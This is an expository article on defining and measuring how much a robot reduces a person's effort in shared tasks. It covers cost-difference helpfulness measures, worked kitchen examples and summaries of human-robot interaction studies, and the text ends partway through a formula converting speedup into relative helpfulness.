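# Measuring how helpful a robot is to its human partner

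## What it means for a robot to help someone

In research on human-robot interaction, helpfulness measures how much a robot reduces the time or effort a task takes, compared with the person doing it alone. This differs from the robot's ability to do its job, because a robot may carry out every instruction correctly and still leave the person with as much to do as before.

*Helpfulness as a Key Metric of Human-Robot Collaboration* (Freedman, Levine and colleagues, 2020) introduces its measure with an example set in a kitchen. Someone takes blueberries out of the refrigerator, and a household robot infers from previous mornings that the person is going to make a blueberry pie. While the cook gets the butter, the robot preheats the oven. The same example can introduce the vocabulary of automated planning, the branch of AI that deals with computing sequences of actions.

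A goal condition is a statement about the world that must be true for a task to count as done, such as "the pie is baked" or "there is a fork on the table." A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the current state of the world to one in which all the goal conditions hold. A task succeeds if they all hold at the end, regardless of who did the work or what it took. A cost function assigns a plan a number based on what it requires, such as steps, seconds or physical exertion. Makespan is the cost measured as the time from the start of the task until the whole team has completed it.

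In the pie example, the cost is the number of steps. The cook needs nine steps alone, which is the solo baseline (the cost of the task without the robot), and six with the robot. The number falls because actions can overlap. Heating the oven and fetching the butter take one step instead of two when they happen together. A step is therefore closer to a unit of time than a unit of labour, so the drop from nine to six is a poor measure of how tired the cook is.

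Both plans produce a pie, so measuring only task success would miss the three steps saved. The benchmark in *Assistance Without Interruption* (2026) therefore has separate scores for the share of episodes in which the overall task succeeded and the steps saved compared with a run without the robot.

The everyday word "help" covers more than saved steps. Saying that the kitchen robot helps the cook can mean that it is trying to benefit the cook (an aim), that it does part of the job (an act), or that the cook is better off than without it (an effect). These often go together, but a robot that brings flour to a cook who has already measured it out is trying to help, and arguably does part of the job, without making the cook better off.

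### Trying to help

Psychologists have given the aim a precise form. Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Help or Hinder*, wanted to explain how people who watch a few shapes moving on a screen decide so quickly that one of them is helping another. In their model one agent pursues an ordinary goal, such as reaching a flower in a maze. A second agent has a reward that depends on the first one's:

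helper's reward = ρ × (the other agent's expected reward) − (cost of the helper's own action)

The factor ρ sets how much weight an agent gives to the other agent's reward relative to its own costs. An agent with a positive ρ is a helper, and one with a negative ρ is a hinderer. The formula is not tied to any particular behaviour, so helping can include pushing the other agent towards the flower, clearing a boulder out of its path or moving aside.

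Twenty adults watched clips of a Large agent and a Small agent in a maze containing a flower and a tree, and judged whether the Large agent's goal was to reach the flower, reach the tree, help the Small agent or hinder it. The 96 clips were made by stopping each of 24 scenarios at four points. Ullman and colleagues used their model to infer the most likely goal from the observed moves. Its probabilities for "helping" correlated with the viewers' judgements at r = 0.86, against 0.67 for a rival model that used only visual cues such as distances and changes in distance. At the end of the full videos, the viewers' favoured goal was also the one the model rated most probable in 23 of the 24 scenarios. The study is small and its setting very simple, but within that setting people do seem to see helping as a goal, and a fairly abstract one.

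Viewers' judgments differed from the model's in one scenario, where the Small agent is already close to the flower when the Large one pushes it a single step nearer and then goes off to the tree. Viewers took the push as strong evidence of helping, even though it changed almost nothing. In the model, it was not strong evidence, because a helper could have saved effort by staying still.

Helping in this sense may not produce a useful result, because the expected reward in the formula comes from the helper's own model of what the other agent wants and will do next. If that model is wrong, the helper can maximize the formula and still achieve nothing. The maze mostly hides this problem because the Large agent's moves never fail and both agents know the whole layout. In a kitchen, actions can fail and the agents may not know where everything is.

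*Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*, by Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg, distinguishes intending to help from actually helping. Its example is a young child who means to help with the grocery shopping but slows the parent down. Knowing the child's intention is not enough to tell whether the shopping went any faster, which requires comparing the trip with the one the parent would have made alone. In the first experiment, a blue agent could move boxes into or out of the way of a red agent, which had limited time to reach a star. Separate groups of 50 people judged what blue intended, whether red would have succeeded without blue, how much effort blue made, and how responsible blue was for the outcome. Blue's intention to help looked about equally clear in two of the scenarios, but people held blue less responsible for the success in the one where red would have reached the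 star anyway.

Over all 30 scenarios, intention and difference made together predicted responsibility at r = 0.93. Intention alone did nearly as well (0.90), and difference made alone did less well (0.68). In a second experiment, with agents that could anticipate and deceive each other, difference made was the slightly better single predictor (0.86 against 0.83). Asking how responsible blue was is also not quite the same as asking whether blue helped. The results still fit the view that people attend separately to an agent's intention and its effect.

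This is why "I was trying to help" doesn't show that the robot helped. Freedman and colleagues mention it as a common explanation after an interaction has gone badly. It describes the robot's aim. The explanation may be true, and may even be a good reason to keep trusting the robot, but it doesn't change how long the pie took to make.

### Doing part of the job

Roboticists also describe help by the robot's role in the work. *Helping People Through Space and Time* (Newman, Aronson and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 200 papers, describes assistive robots as "autonomous in action but subordinate in goal". The user alone sets the goal, and the robot chooses its own actions to reach it. This puts assistive robots between a white cane, which controls neither its actions nor its goals, and a traditional robot, which in the survey's account has full control over both.

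Many kinds of acts fit this description. A robot helping someone eat can bring food to their mouth, guide their hand into position, or shine a light on a morsel that would be easy to pick up next. A headset that displays the best path for cleaning a room also helps, though it touches nothing in the room.

Newman and colleagues offer their account of assistance as a perspective rather than a test, and they remark that almost any robot is assistive to someone. This suits a survey that compares wheelchairs, tutors and robot arms, but it is less useful for telling a good assistant from a poor one. They do consider benefit in two places. They treat the user working unaided as a baseline that the robot can try to improve on, and they require, as a minimum, that a robot acting on the environment leave it in a more desirable state. But a robot that tidies a room meets that minimum even if the owner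 had to spend the afternoon telling it where things go. They also warn that badly timed actions can leave the user and robot undoing each other's work, even though both are acting towards the same goal. How much of the job the robot did is worth knowing, but it describes what the robot did, not how much the person benefited.

### Leaving the person better off

From here on, "helpfulness" means the effect. Freedman and colleagues call a robot's plan helpful if it makes the task take less effort than the human would need alone. They measure helpfulness as the effort of working alone minus the effort of working together, which for the pie is nine minus six, or three.

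Others have arrived at much the same idea. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, in *Should I Help?*, define help as an optional contribution that makes a particular task easier for someone, whether in time, in effort or on some other suitable measure. Their simplest case is a job that two can share. If the person's skill is s_h, the job takes the person a time proportional to 1/s_h. A robot of skill s_r working alongside brings this down to 1/(s_h + s_r), and the value of the help is the time saved:

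1/s_h − 1/(s_h + s_r)

If a person needs an hour to do a job alone, an equally skilled robot saves 30 minutes and one a quarter as skilled saves 12. The formula assumes that skills add up, so the worst robot it allows has no skill and saves nothing. For jobs that only one of the two can do, Ramnauth and colleagues also consider the change in success rate, s_r − s_h, which is negative when the robot is worse at the job than the person. A measure of a robot's effect must allow negative values to account for robots that get in the way.

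They also list the downsides of receiving help. A person may look incompetent to others, feel less pride in the result, owe the helper something, or lose a chance to learn. They suspect that embarrassment and obligation matter less when the helper is a robot. The lost chance to learn presumably matters just as much, so a beginner who wanted to learn to bake could be worse off because the robot saved them three steps.

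Psychologists who study helping in children and animals disagree about whether help needs a result. In *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour*, Kopp, Kanngiesser and colleagues (2024) count an action as prosocial only if it is voluntary, intentional and actually benefits someone else. Li, Déniz and colleagues (2025) reply in *Prosociality is centred on intentions, not outcomes* that the intention is enough. For them, a toddler whose clumsy assistance slows a task down has still acted prosocially, and researchers who discard such cases miss the early stages of the ability they are studying, as linguists would if they ignored babbling. Li, Déniz and colleagues also ask whether the recipient, the helper or the researcher should judge if there was a benefit, and when, since food shared in kindness may turn out to be contaminated.

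This seems right as an argument about how to study minds. But Li and colleagues grant that outcomes are what matter for questions about evolution, because natural selection works only on what actually happens. Outcomes are also what matter to someone deciding whether to keep a robot in the kitchen. The questions about benefit remain, though, and choosing a cost function answers them by stipulation. The cost function sets what to count and the goal conditions set when to stop counting, so anything outside those limits, such as the cook's pride or the washing-up, goes unmeasured.

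### Why "help" is not a list of goal conditions

A planner, the program that computes plans, needs goal conditions before it can start. A programmer can write these down for baking a pie, but not for "help the cook". According to Freedman and colleagues, nobody can state criteria for helping without knowing the other agent's goals, and the criteria change whenever those goals do. Boiling a pot of water is very useful to someone making spaghetti but no use to someone baking a pie. The robot has to infer the goal from what the cook does, and it can get this wrong. For example, it might see the cook take out blueberries and heat the oven for a pie when the cook is making a smoothie.

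Goals also change for reasons a robot may be unable to observe. *Robots That Take Initiative* (Patel and Chernova, 2026) presents a formal model in which the value of a goal depends on the state of the world and on a hidden state that includes the person's hunger and fatigue and the influence of other people. Watering the plants is worth more when the soil is dry, and a cooked meal is worth more to someone hungry. Patel and Chernova think a robot can expect to know the goal exactly only in factory-like work, where the same well-defined job, such as assembling a product in several steps, is repeated. At the other end of their scale, a robot receives no goal and has to work out from past behaviour what anyone might need.

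Assistance games are a family of mathematical models in which a person and an assistant share one reward, but the assistant cannot observe what the reward depends on. In the environment of *AssistanceZero* (2025), the hidden part can take roughly 10^400 values, too many to list the possible goals in advance. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), the person's preference may also change from one round to the next.

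When several people are present, a robot needs to determine whose goals to serve. Newman and colleagues describe a tutoring robot that could serve the teacher by keeping to the curriculum, or the student by following the student's interests. They see no general technical solution, and advise designers to write down whom the robot is assisting and where those people's goals conflict.

Asking the person for a list has limits. Falcone and Castelfranchi (1999), in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, observe that people often delegate with incomplete or mistaken knowledge, so the task they hand over may be useless to them or even damage their other goals. They grade help by how far the helper departs from the request. If the cook asks the robot to preheat the large oven, literal help is doing just that. Overhelp is also fetching the pie plate. Critical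 help is getting the same result another way, perhaps with the small oven because it heats faster. In hyper-critical help, the robot acts on an interest the cook overlooked, for example by leaving the oven off because the blueberries have gone mouldy. Each departure can serve the cook better than literal help, but also makes it more likely that the cook gets something other than what they asked for.

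Even if the robot knows for certain that the cook wants a pie, "the pie is baked" fails as a goal condition for helping, because the cook's own nine-step plan satisfies it while the robot stands idle. Goal conditions describe only the final state, and the finished pie is the same whether or not the robot helps. Whether the robot helped depends on what it took to make the pie, compared with what it would have taken the cook alone.

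## Cases where the robot meets its goal and the person is not helped

Freedman and colleagues give three short, invented examples of robots that do what their task description asks without being much use to anyone.

In one case, a robot helps with the groceries by carrying a single bag of pretzels to the kitchen, while the person carries everything else, including heavy milk cartons and canned food. The groceries all reach the kitchen, and the robot brought in some of them, but too few to matter. It may not have saved the person even one trip, because someone who has to make four trips for the heavy things can probably carry the pretzels on one of them.

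In another case, a robot walks around the edge of a carpet to keep out of the way of someone vacuuming it. The robot trips over the cord and unplugs the vacuum, and the person has to stop and plug it back in. The robot meets its goal of staying off the carpet, and the carpet presumably still gets clean, but the person has more to do than they would have without the robot. Staying off the carpet is a proxy for staying out of the person's way, but the robot can also get in the way without stepping on the carpet.

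The usual design of planners makes this kind of mistake likely. According to Freedman and colleagues, the type of interaction normally affects only which goal the robot adopts, and the planner then accepts any sequence of actions that reaches it. They suggest that the planner should also consider helpfulness along the way. When it otherwise rates two unfinished plans equally, a robot assisting someone should pursue the one that helps more, while a robot doing its own work near someone should pursue the one whose effect on that person, good or bad, is smallest. In the vacuuming example, this would work only if the robot's model of the room included the cord and the chance of tripping over it.

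In the last example, an adult wants a quiet afternoon, and a robot hides all the musical instruments and the television remote from some noisy children. The adult gets quiet only until the children find the hiding place. The robot still meets its goal because "The instruments are in the other room" is true when it finishes, and a goal condition doesn't require anything to stay true afterwards unless someone writes that in.

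Hiding the instruments helps the adult, but the children then have to search for their things. Freedman and colleagues allow for adversarial interactions, where the robot's job is to make another agent's task harder, and this seems to be one. Anyone who claims that the robot helped therefore has to specify whom it helped.

A robot can also hinder a bystander when nobody wants it to. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) simulates an assistant, a user and a bystander on a small grid with walls and movable boxes. The assistant learned either to increase the user's influence over what happened next, or to infer the user's goal and act on it. The bystander had less influence than with an assistant that acted at random in 27% to 96% of the layouts, depending on what the assistant could do and how it had learned. The 96% came from an assistant that inferred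 the user's goal and could freeze the bystander in place for three time steps. In another layout, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them ended up on the square the bystander was trying to reach.

The percentages measure the bystander's influence rather than effort, and they use an assistant that acts at random as the baseline rather than no assistant, so they don't show how often the bystander had more work to do. They do show that an assistant can help its user and leave someone else worse off, even when nobody intends it. A measure covering only the user would miss this.

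### Help that leaves no trace in the result

An action can also save a person work without meeting any goal condition. In *How to be Helpful?*, Mangin, Roncone and Scassellati (2022) had people build a small table with help from Baxter, a two-armed research robot. The table had a top, four legs, eight plastic connectors and 16 screws. The person did all the assembly, while the robot fetched parts and the screwdriver, held pieces steady and cleared away what was no longer needed.

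The goal condition here is that the table is assembled. Holding a leg steady doesn't attach it, and leaves no trace on the table once the robot lets go. The robot also brings the screwdriver and later takes it away, so it would get no credit for either trip if we compared the room before and after.

Four people built the table twice, once with all of this support and once with instructions to prefer that the robot not hold parts. They finished 13.2% faster on average with full support, though four people is a very small sample. The robot fetched and cleared up in both conditions, so the comparison tests the effect of its holding parts.

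Mangin and colleagues also built the distinction between success and help into the robot's planning model. The work moves on to the next step even if the robot fails to bring the necessary parts, because they assume the person will make up for it. The table gets built either way, but the robot loses reward whenever the person has to fetch or clear away something the robot should have handled.

Roboticists call such actions supportive behaviours. Weir (2015), in *Can robots make good teammates?*, describes work on them by Brad Hayes, then a doctoral student in the same Yale laboratory. They appeal partly because the robot doesn't need the mechanical skill to do the whole job, so one that can't drive a screw can still help by holding the leg. Hayes and Scassellati (2015), in *Effective Robot Teammate Behaviors For Supporting Sequential Manipulation Tasks*, present an algorithm that plans supportive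 behaviours to reduce a teammate's mental and physical burden. Grigore, Mangin and colleagues, in *Predicting Supportive Behaviors for Human-Robot Collaboration*, present a model that predicts which of these behaviours to offer, though they trained and tested it only in simulation.

*Supportive Actions for Manipulation in Human-Robot Coworker Teams* (Bansal, Newbury and colleagues, 2020) defines a supportive action as one that reduces potential interference with others but is not necessary for completing the task. The definition doesn't require the action to make anyone's work easier. As an example of a supportive action, when two players reset a chessboard, the one with the black pieces might push a white piece towards the other player.

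In one experiment, a person and a robot sat across a table, and each had to move six blocks of their own colour to their own side. One version of the robot moved only its own blocks. A supportive version sometimes moved one of the person's blocks closer to them first, so that the two wouldn't later reach for the same spot. The supportive robot took longer to finish its task, 209 seconds against 163. In the harder of two layouts it had to stop less often to avoid the person's arm, and the 16 people in the analysis rated it more highly as a coworker. But the person's completion time did not fall significantly in either layout.

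Those people may have gained something other than time, such as not having a robot arm repeatedly stop in front of them. But an action doesn't automatically help the person just because the robot's task doesn't require it.

### Why success does not determine help

As with the pie, success depends only on the state in which a run ends, while help depends on how the run's cost compares with the solo baseline. Two runs of the same task can end in the same state but have different costs for the person. If the solo baseline is the same for both, the amount of help differs, so task success alone is not enough to determine how much the robot helped.

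Judging success by the end state alone also fits how researchers run experiments. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026) uses the rules of a game to determine success from the state of the task, and records time, the cost of actions and the person's workload separately. It also warns that its averages for time and cost include failed runs, so low values don't show that the work was efficient; a run can be short because everyone gave up. A low cost counts as help only if the job got done or the person had less left to do afterwards.

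The clearest numbers on how much effort can vary between equally good results come from outside robotics. In *From Task Success to Productive Success*, Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026) studied people working with AI agents through text. They measured the effort a session took in tokens (words or pieces of words), adding what the user wrote to half of what the agent wrote, because reading is usually faster than writing. Among the travel-planning sessions with the highest quality rating, this total ranged from 854 to 60,324, about a 70-fold difference. They call a good result that took little effort a "productive success" and one that took a lot a "costly success".

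Two travel plans with the same rating can still differ, and some users may have enjoyed a long conversation about their holiday. But the argument needs only one pair of runs that end in the same state and take different amounts of effort from the person, however rare or small such differences are. The groceries provide that pair, because the kitchen looks the same whether the robot carried the pretzels or the milk.

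So far the argument shows only that a robot's success doesn't determine how much it helped, since both runs might have been easier than working alone. To show that success also doesn't determine whether the robot helped at all, we need one run that is easier for the person than working alone and one that is harder. Suppose one robot holds the vacuum's cord out of the way and another trips over it. The carpet ends up clean in both cases, but the first robot lets the person finish sooner than they would have alone, and the second makes them finish later.

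### Could effort be part of the goal?

One objection is that these robots had badly written goals. The goal could have been "the groceries are in the kitchen and the person has carried at most two bags". A planner can handle this by including a count of the bags the person has carried in the state. Success then depends partly on the person's effort, and the robot with the pretzels correctly fails.

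A limit of two bags would be a big improvement for someone who had eight to bring in, but someone who had only two would meet it even if the robot did nothing. Choosing a sensible limit therefore requires knowing what the person would have carried alone, which is the comparison that the goal was meant to replace. Mangin and colleagues face the same problem when they discuss how to set their robot's rewards. They relate the reward for fetching a tool to the time the person would have needed to fetch it, but caution that such rewards are not guaranteed to match what the robot's behaviour is worth to the user.

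A goal condition is also either true or false, so it can't measure how much the robot helps. If there are eight bags and the goal is to leave the person at most two, a robot that leaves two does as well as one that leaves none, and a robot that leaves three fails just as the pretzel carrier does. Adding a condition for each bag, with more credit for meeting the stricter ones, would only be a longer way of writing a cost function.

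Someone also has to know the task before they can write the limit. A robot that can't yet tell whether the cook is making a pie or a smoothie can't determine which of the cook's steps to limit, or to what number. A general rule such as "stay off the carpet" avoids this problem, but the vacuuming example shows that such a rule can easily fail to cover the work it was meant to prevent.

One version of the objection succeeds. If the goal explicitly requires the task to be less of a burden on the person than doing it alone, then meeting the goal is helping, by definition. But the robot, or whoever evaluates it, still has to estimate what the person would have done alone, because that comparison is part of the goal.

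### When the robot does the whole job

Another objection is that the examples all leave the person with work to do. If the robot brings in every bag while the person sits down, the person's effort seems to be zero, and the robot has saved them the whole solo baseline. In that case, meeting the goal appears to help the person as much as possible.

Even when a robot completes a task, someone usually has to tell it what to do, check that it did it, and fix what it got wrong. Freedman and colleagues note that a robot might be more helpful if it left some tasks alone, because managing it would add to the person's mental load. For a small job, giving the instructions can easily take longer than doing the work. A person who has to ask for a fork, explain which drawer it is in and send back a spoon would have had less to do if they had fetched the fork themselves.

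Zhang, Knibbe and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration*, studied the effort people put into communicating with a robot. Each of 32 people gave instructions to a robot in two staged tasks, one in a grocery store and one in a hospital laboratory. The robot interpreted indirect requests correctly for some people and incorrectly for others. It also either said what it had understood before acting or simply acted. People reported more effort in communicating when the robot misunderstood them, and also when it confirmed its understanding aloud. In interviews, people whose robot misunderstood them said they had to work out from its behaviour whether it had understood, and then plan their next request around the mistakes it might make.

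The statistics are shaky because each group had only eight people, and several estimates in the model of effort have the same, implausibly small standard error, which can be a sign that the fitting went wrong. The interviews are probably better evidence. In them, people valued the spoken confirmations more when mistakes would have had serious consequences. This suggests that less communication is not always better, because it saves people the effort of checking but can leave them with unnoticed errors to fix.

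The people in this study worked alongside the robot rather than handing over a whole job. But handing over a job also requires the robot to understand what the person wants, so the person faces the same demands on their time and effort. These may decrease as the robot learns. If it has to learn only once where the cans go, and then puts them away correctly for years, it can save the person more effort than a long first explanation took, but it may never do so if it needs the explanation every week.

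### When success and help coincide

A robot that meets its goal helps the person if they would otherwise have had to do the job themselves, the result doesn't need redoing, and instructing, waiting for and checking the robot takes less time and effort than doing the job. A dishwasher usually meets all three conditions. If the person can't do the job alone, for example because they can't reach the shelf, the robot's success helps them as long as they wanted the job done and the result was worth the effort of getting the robot to do it.

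The reverse, that help implies success, also requires that the robot can't help without finishing the job. The table-building robot doesn't meet this condition, because if someone gives up with three legs attached, the robot may still have saved them a good deal of fetching and holding.

A simple model shows when success rates are a fair substitute for helpfulness. Suppose that a job costs the person *B* alone, and that the robot completes it with probability *p*. The person spends *m* on dealing with the robot whether or not it succeeds, and if it fails they have to do the whole job themselves. Then

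average helpfulness = *pB* − *m*

The robot helps on average only if its success rate *p* is greater than *m*/*B*, where *m* is the time the person spends attending to the robot and *B* is the time the person would take to do the job alone. If the job takes the person ten minutes alone and the robot needs three minutes of attention, the robot has to succeed more than 30% of the time. When two robots do the same job and need the same amount of attention, the one that succeeds more often helps more.

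Robots often differ in how much attention they need from people. *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025) tests a system in which the person and the robot decide through conversation who does what, and compares it with a simpler baseline that relies on a language model. Averaged over three real-world tasks, the conversational system succeeded 77.8% of the time and required 94.3 seconds of human effort, while the baseline succeeded 27.8% of the time and required 23.3 seconds.

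Whether the conversational system or the baseline helps more depends on how long the job would take the person alone. If we treat the averages as coming from a single task and assume that the person must redo the whole job after a failure, the two systems save the same amount of time on a job that would take the person about 142 seconds. On a ten-minute job, the conversational system would save a little over six minutes on average, and the baseline about two and a half. On a two-minute job, the conversational system would save nothing on average, while the baseline would save about ten seconds, despite failing almost three times out of four.

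## Helpfulness as a difference in cost

Programs that recognize what a person is doing often need so many observations that little of the plan is left to help with by the time they identify it. Freedman and Zilberstein (2017) addressed this in *Integration of Planning with Recognition for Responsive Interaction Using Classical Planners* by having a robot plan its response while it was still working out the person's goal. To measure the benefit of the interaction, they used the cost difference from the pie example. Freedman and colleagues later built this difference, written *H*, into a set of related definitions.

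The simplest definition applies to a joint plan, meaning a single plan that assigns actions to both the person and the robot:

*H* = cost(person's plan alone) − cost(joint plan)

Any cost function works, as long as it is the same for both plans. If nobody knows how the person would have done the task alone, Freedman and colleagues assume the lowest-cost plan that works, which makes *H* a lower bound. For example, the cook might be able to make the blueberry pie alone in nine steps, but would actually take twelve because of repeated trips to the refrigerator. If the joint plan takes six steps, the robot saves the cook six steps, but *H* is only three.

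A joint plan assumes that both partners know the goal and have settled who does what. A robot that joins in partway through has to fit its actions around the person's, so there is a separate definition for what Freedman and colleagues call a responsive plan:

*H* = cost(person's plan alone) − cost(what the two do once the robot has responded to the person and the person has responded to the robot)

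The person's response belongs in the formula because people change what they do when someone helps them. Freedman and colleagues cite Santamaria and Rosenbaum (2011), who found that people hurry towards a door that someone is holding open for them. *H* should include both the effort they save by not opening the door and the small extra effort of hurrying. The person may also fail to respond. If the robot has already fetched the butter but the cook doesn't notice and goes to the refrigerator anyway, the cost still includes the trip that the robot could have saved.

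### Comparing help across tasks

*H* has the same units as the cost, so it can be larger for a bigger task. Freedman and colleagues contrast moving one large piece of furniture across a room with loading all the furniture in the room onto a truck. Someone can consider moving the single piece alone, and any help is a bonus. Before starting on the truck, they would probably want to know that the robot will do a worthwhile part of the job. If it won't, they might wait until it can or find another helper. Saving ten minutes could remove most of the work of moving the single piece but be barely noticeable when loading the truck.

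Relative helpfulness adjusts for this by dividing by the solo baseline:

relative helpfulness = (cost alone − cost together) / cost alone

For the pie, this is 3/9, so the robot removed a third of the cost. Freedman and colleagues credit this version to Levine's 2019 doctoral thesis, *Risk-bounded coordination of human-robot teams through concurrent intent recognition and adaptation*, which is about robots that infer a teammate's intentions and choose actions that are safe enough given what they might have got wrong.

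Normalized helpfulness divides by the most that the two could have saved:

normalized helpfulness = *H* / (cost alone − cost of the best joint plan)

The best joint plan is the lowest-cost plan in which the person and the robot work together from the start. If the pie takes them at least six steps, the robot's normalized helpfulness is 3/3, or 1. If they could have done it in five, its helpfulness is 3/4.

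Relative helpfulness is the more useful number for someone deciding whether to have the robot around. Normalized helpfulness is more useful to the engineer who programs it, because it shows how much of the available help the robot's decisions delivered. The two can differ a lot, as can be seen by putting some invented times, in minutes, on the groceries, the vacuuming, the furniture and a loaf of bread:

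| Task | Alone | With the robot | Best joint plan | *H* | Relative | Normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groceries (robot carries the pretzels) | 10 | 9.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Vacuuming (robot unplugs the vacuum) | 20 | 22 | 16 | −2 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Moving one sofa | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Loading the truck | 300 | 240 | 150 | 60 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Baking bread | 60 | 54 | 54 | 6 | 0.1 | 1 |

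With these numbers, the robot that carries the pretzels scores just above zero, and the one that trips over the cord scores below zero. Among the other three cases, a different one scores highest on each measure. The robot saves the most time on the truck and the largest fraction of the work on the sofa. Its normalized score is highest for the bread because most of the hour is oven time that no helper could shorten, and the robot saved all six minutes that could be saved.

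The measures can rank robots differently even on a single task. *H* and relative helpfulness always give the same order for two robots helping the same person with the same job, because the solo baseline is the same for both. Normalized helpfulness may not, because the best joint plan depends on what each robot can do. Suppose the robot with the pretzels is too weak to lift anything heavier. The half minute it saved is then the most it could have saved, so its normalized helpfulness is 1 instead of 0.1. A stronger robot that saved three minutes out of a possible five would score only 0.6, despite helping six times as much. A high normalized score therefore indicates that the robot planned well, but not necessarily that it helped much.

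### Zero, negative and infinite help

*H* is zero if the robot stands idle or does something irrelevant to the task. At the other extreme, relative helpfulness is 1 if the robot already has a pie ready, so nobody needs to do anything. Freedman and colleagues expect ordinary collaboration to fall between 0 and 1.

Helpfulness can be negative because the robot has an adversarial role, or because it means well but is clumsy and, for example, keeps dropping the flour and the pie plates. Relative helpfulness has no lower limit. A robot that turns a ten-minute job into a forty-minute one scores −3.

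*H* can be infinite because automated planning, by convention, assigns an infinite cost to a problem with no solution. If the cook always burns the pie when working alone and the robot never does, the solo baseline is infinite and so is *H*. If the robot cuts the oven's power cord, the joint cost is infinite and *H* is minus infinity.

*Proactive Robotic Assistance via Theory of Mind* (2022) has a less drastic example. Bob wants to tell Alice about plans for Eve's birthday party and doesn't realize that Eve is standing just outside the open door. Once Eve has overheard, nothing can make the plans secret again, so Bob can't reach his goal at any cost. A robot called Pepper can prevent this by closing the door or warning Bob, which makes its helpfulness infinite. This result depends on using what Bob would have done as the baseline, since he could presumably have closed the door himself if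 he had known Eve was there.

An infinite score is a fair way to record that the person could not have succeeded without the robot, but it has little other use. A robot that takes a minute to reach something on a high shelf gets the same score as one that takes an hour, if the person could never have reached it. A single infinite value also makes the average over any set of tasks infinite. Relative helpfulness doesn't solve this, because it would require dividing infinity by infinity. Normalized helpfulness has the same problem, and it is also undefined for a robot that can't help at all, such as a vacuum robot with no arms in a task that consists of picking things up. The most such a robot could save is zero, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

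One solution is to assign a value to the goals as well as a cost to the actions. Patel and Chernova compare a run with the robot to a run without it, and subtract the change in total cost from the change in the value of the goals achieved. If the cook would have burned the pie without the robot, the robot's contribution is a finite number, equal to what the pie is worth to the cook minus any increase in cost. If the robot doesn't change which goals are achieved, and its actions cost nothing, the formula reduces to *H* with only the person's costs counted. The drawback is that somebody has to decide what a pie is worth.

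### Simulated cooks

Freedman and colleagues tried out the definitions in Foodworld, a version of a classic planning problem about stacking blocks. To make a dish, an agent stacks the right items in the right order. A blueberry pie, for example, is a pan with butter, dough, blueberries and sugar on top. An agent can hold one item at a time and can take only the top item of a stack. In each step, an agent picks up an item, puts one down or does nothing, and two agents act at the same time. The cost is the number of steps.

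There were twelve items, six dishes and two kitchens. In the organized kitchen, almost every item stood on its own. In the cluttered one, the items were in six stacks of up to three. A*, a standard search algorithm, found the lowest-cost plan for each dish, both for one agent and for two.

| Dish (items) | Organized: alone | Organized: together | Organized: relative | Cluttered: alone | Cluttered: together | Cluttered: relative |
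|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar cookie (3) | 6 | 4 | 0.333 | 10 | 6 | 0.4 |
| Blueberry pie (5) | 10 | 6 | 0.4 | 16 | 8 | 0.5 |
| Fudge (4) | 8 | 5 | 0.375 | 12 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Jelly donut (3) | 6 | 4 | 0.333 | 14 | 8 | 0.429 |
| Chocolate-chip cookie (3) | 6 | 4 | 0.333 | 12 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Cake (5) | 12 | 6 | 0.5 | 12 | 6 | 0.5 |

A lone cook needs ten steps to make the pie here instead of nine because Foodworld has its own set of actions. Clutter raises this to sixteen, but it raises the number of steps with the robot only from six to eight, so *H* doubles from four to eight. Across all six dishes, clutter adds 28 steps for a lone cook and only 11 for the pair.

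Relative helpfulness is higher in the cluttered kitchen for five of the six dishes. Freedman and colleagues explain that clutter gives the robot more chances to be useful, since it can unstack things the person would otherwise have to rummage through. Cake stays at 0.5, which fits this explanation. A lone cook needs twelve steps to make it in either kitchen, so clutter adds no work for the robot to take over.

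None of the dishes scores above 0.5, the value for two equally capable agents who split the work evenly and never wait for each other. Higher scores are possible, for example when two jars have to swap places on a crowded shelf. Someone who can hold only one jar at a time needs six moves, because they have to put the first jar down somewhere else before moving the second. Two people can each pick up a jar and put it where the other one was, which takes two steps. Relative helpfulness is then (6 − 2)/6, or about 0.67.

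Normalized helpfulness is 1 for every dish in both kitchens because the search always found the best joint plan. The table therefore can't show whether a robot that makes its own decisions would choose well. Freedman and colleagues looked at this in another simulation, where the robot had to recognize the dish from the cook's actions. It did nothing for two steps, identified the pie, and then helped. The cook and robot still finished in six steps, so *H* was four, the same as with the best joint plan.

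The robot could wait without delaying the pie because two agents can take twelve actions in six steps, and a pie needs only ten. A cake takes a lone cook twelve actions, which would fill all six steps, so the same wait would probably have delayed it. How much a robot can help may depend largely on how much slack the task has, as well as on how quickly the robot works out what is going on.

No people took part in the experiments because Freedman and colleagues were writing during the pandemic, when studies with human subjects were unsafe. A search algorithm controlled the cook as well as the robot. The table shows how much two perfect planners can save each other in a simple world. A real cook might overlook the robot's contribution or have to reach around the robot, but Foodworld doesn't model either possibility.

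### Estimating help before the task is finished

It is easy to calculate *H* after the task, when the goal and the actions are known. A robot that uses *H* to choose its actions needs an estimate partway through. Freedman and colleagues propose building one from heuristics, quick estimates of the remaining cost that many planners already compute:

estimated help from now on = estimated cost for the person to finish alone − estimated cost for the two to finish together

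To score a whole plan, the planner adds the help given so far. Computing that help can be slow, because the planner may have to run a new search to find the person's cost of reaching the same point alone.

When the robot doesn't control the joint plan, it has to use its best guess at the goal and predict what the person will do. Assuming the robot does nothing more would make the prediction easy, but would also set the estimated help to zero. Freedman and colleagues instead multiply the joint cost by the share of the work they expect the person to do. This changes what the robot estimates. If the person would need ten more steps alone and the two would need six together, the original definition puts the help still to come at four steps. If the person is expected to do half of the joint work, the adjusted formula gives 10 − 3 = 7. A robot guided by that estimate would have a reason to take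 over some of the person's work even when that doesn't finish the job sooner.

### Converting speedup into relative helpfulness

Some later benchmarks for household assistants report a speedup instead of relative helpfulness:

speedup = (length of the task alone / length with the robot) − 1

If *r* is relative helpfulness measured in the same units, the length with the robot is (1 − *r*) times the length alone. Substituting this gives

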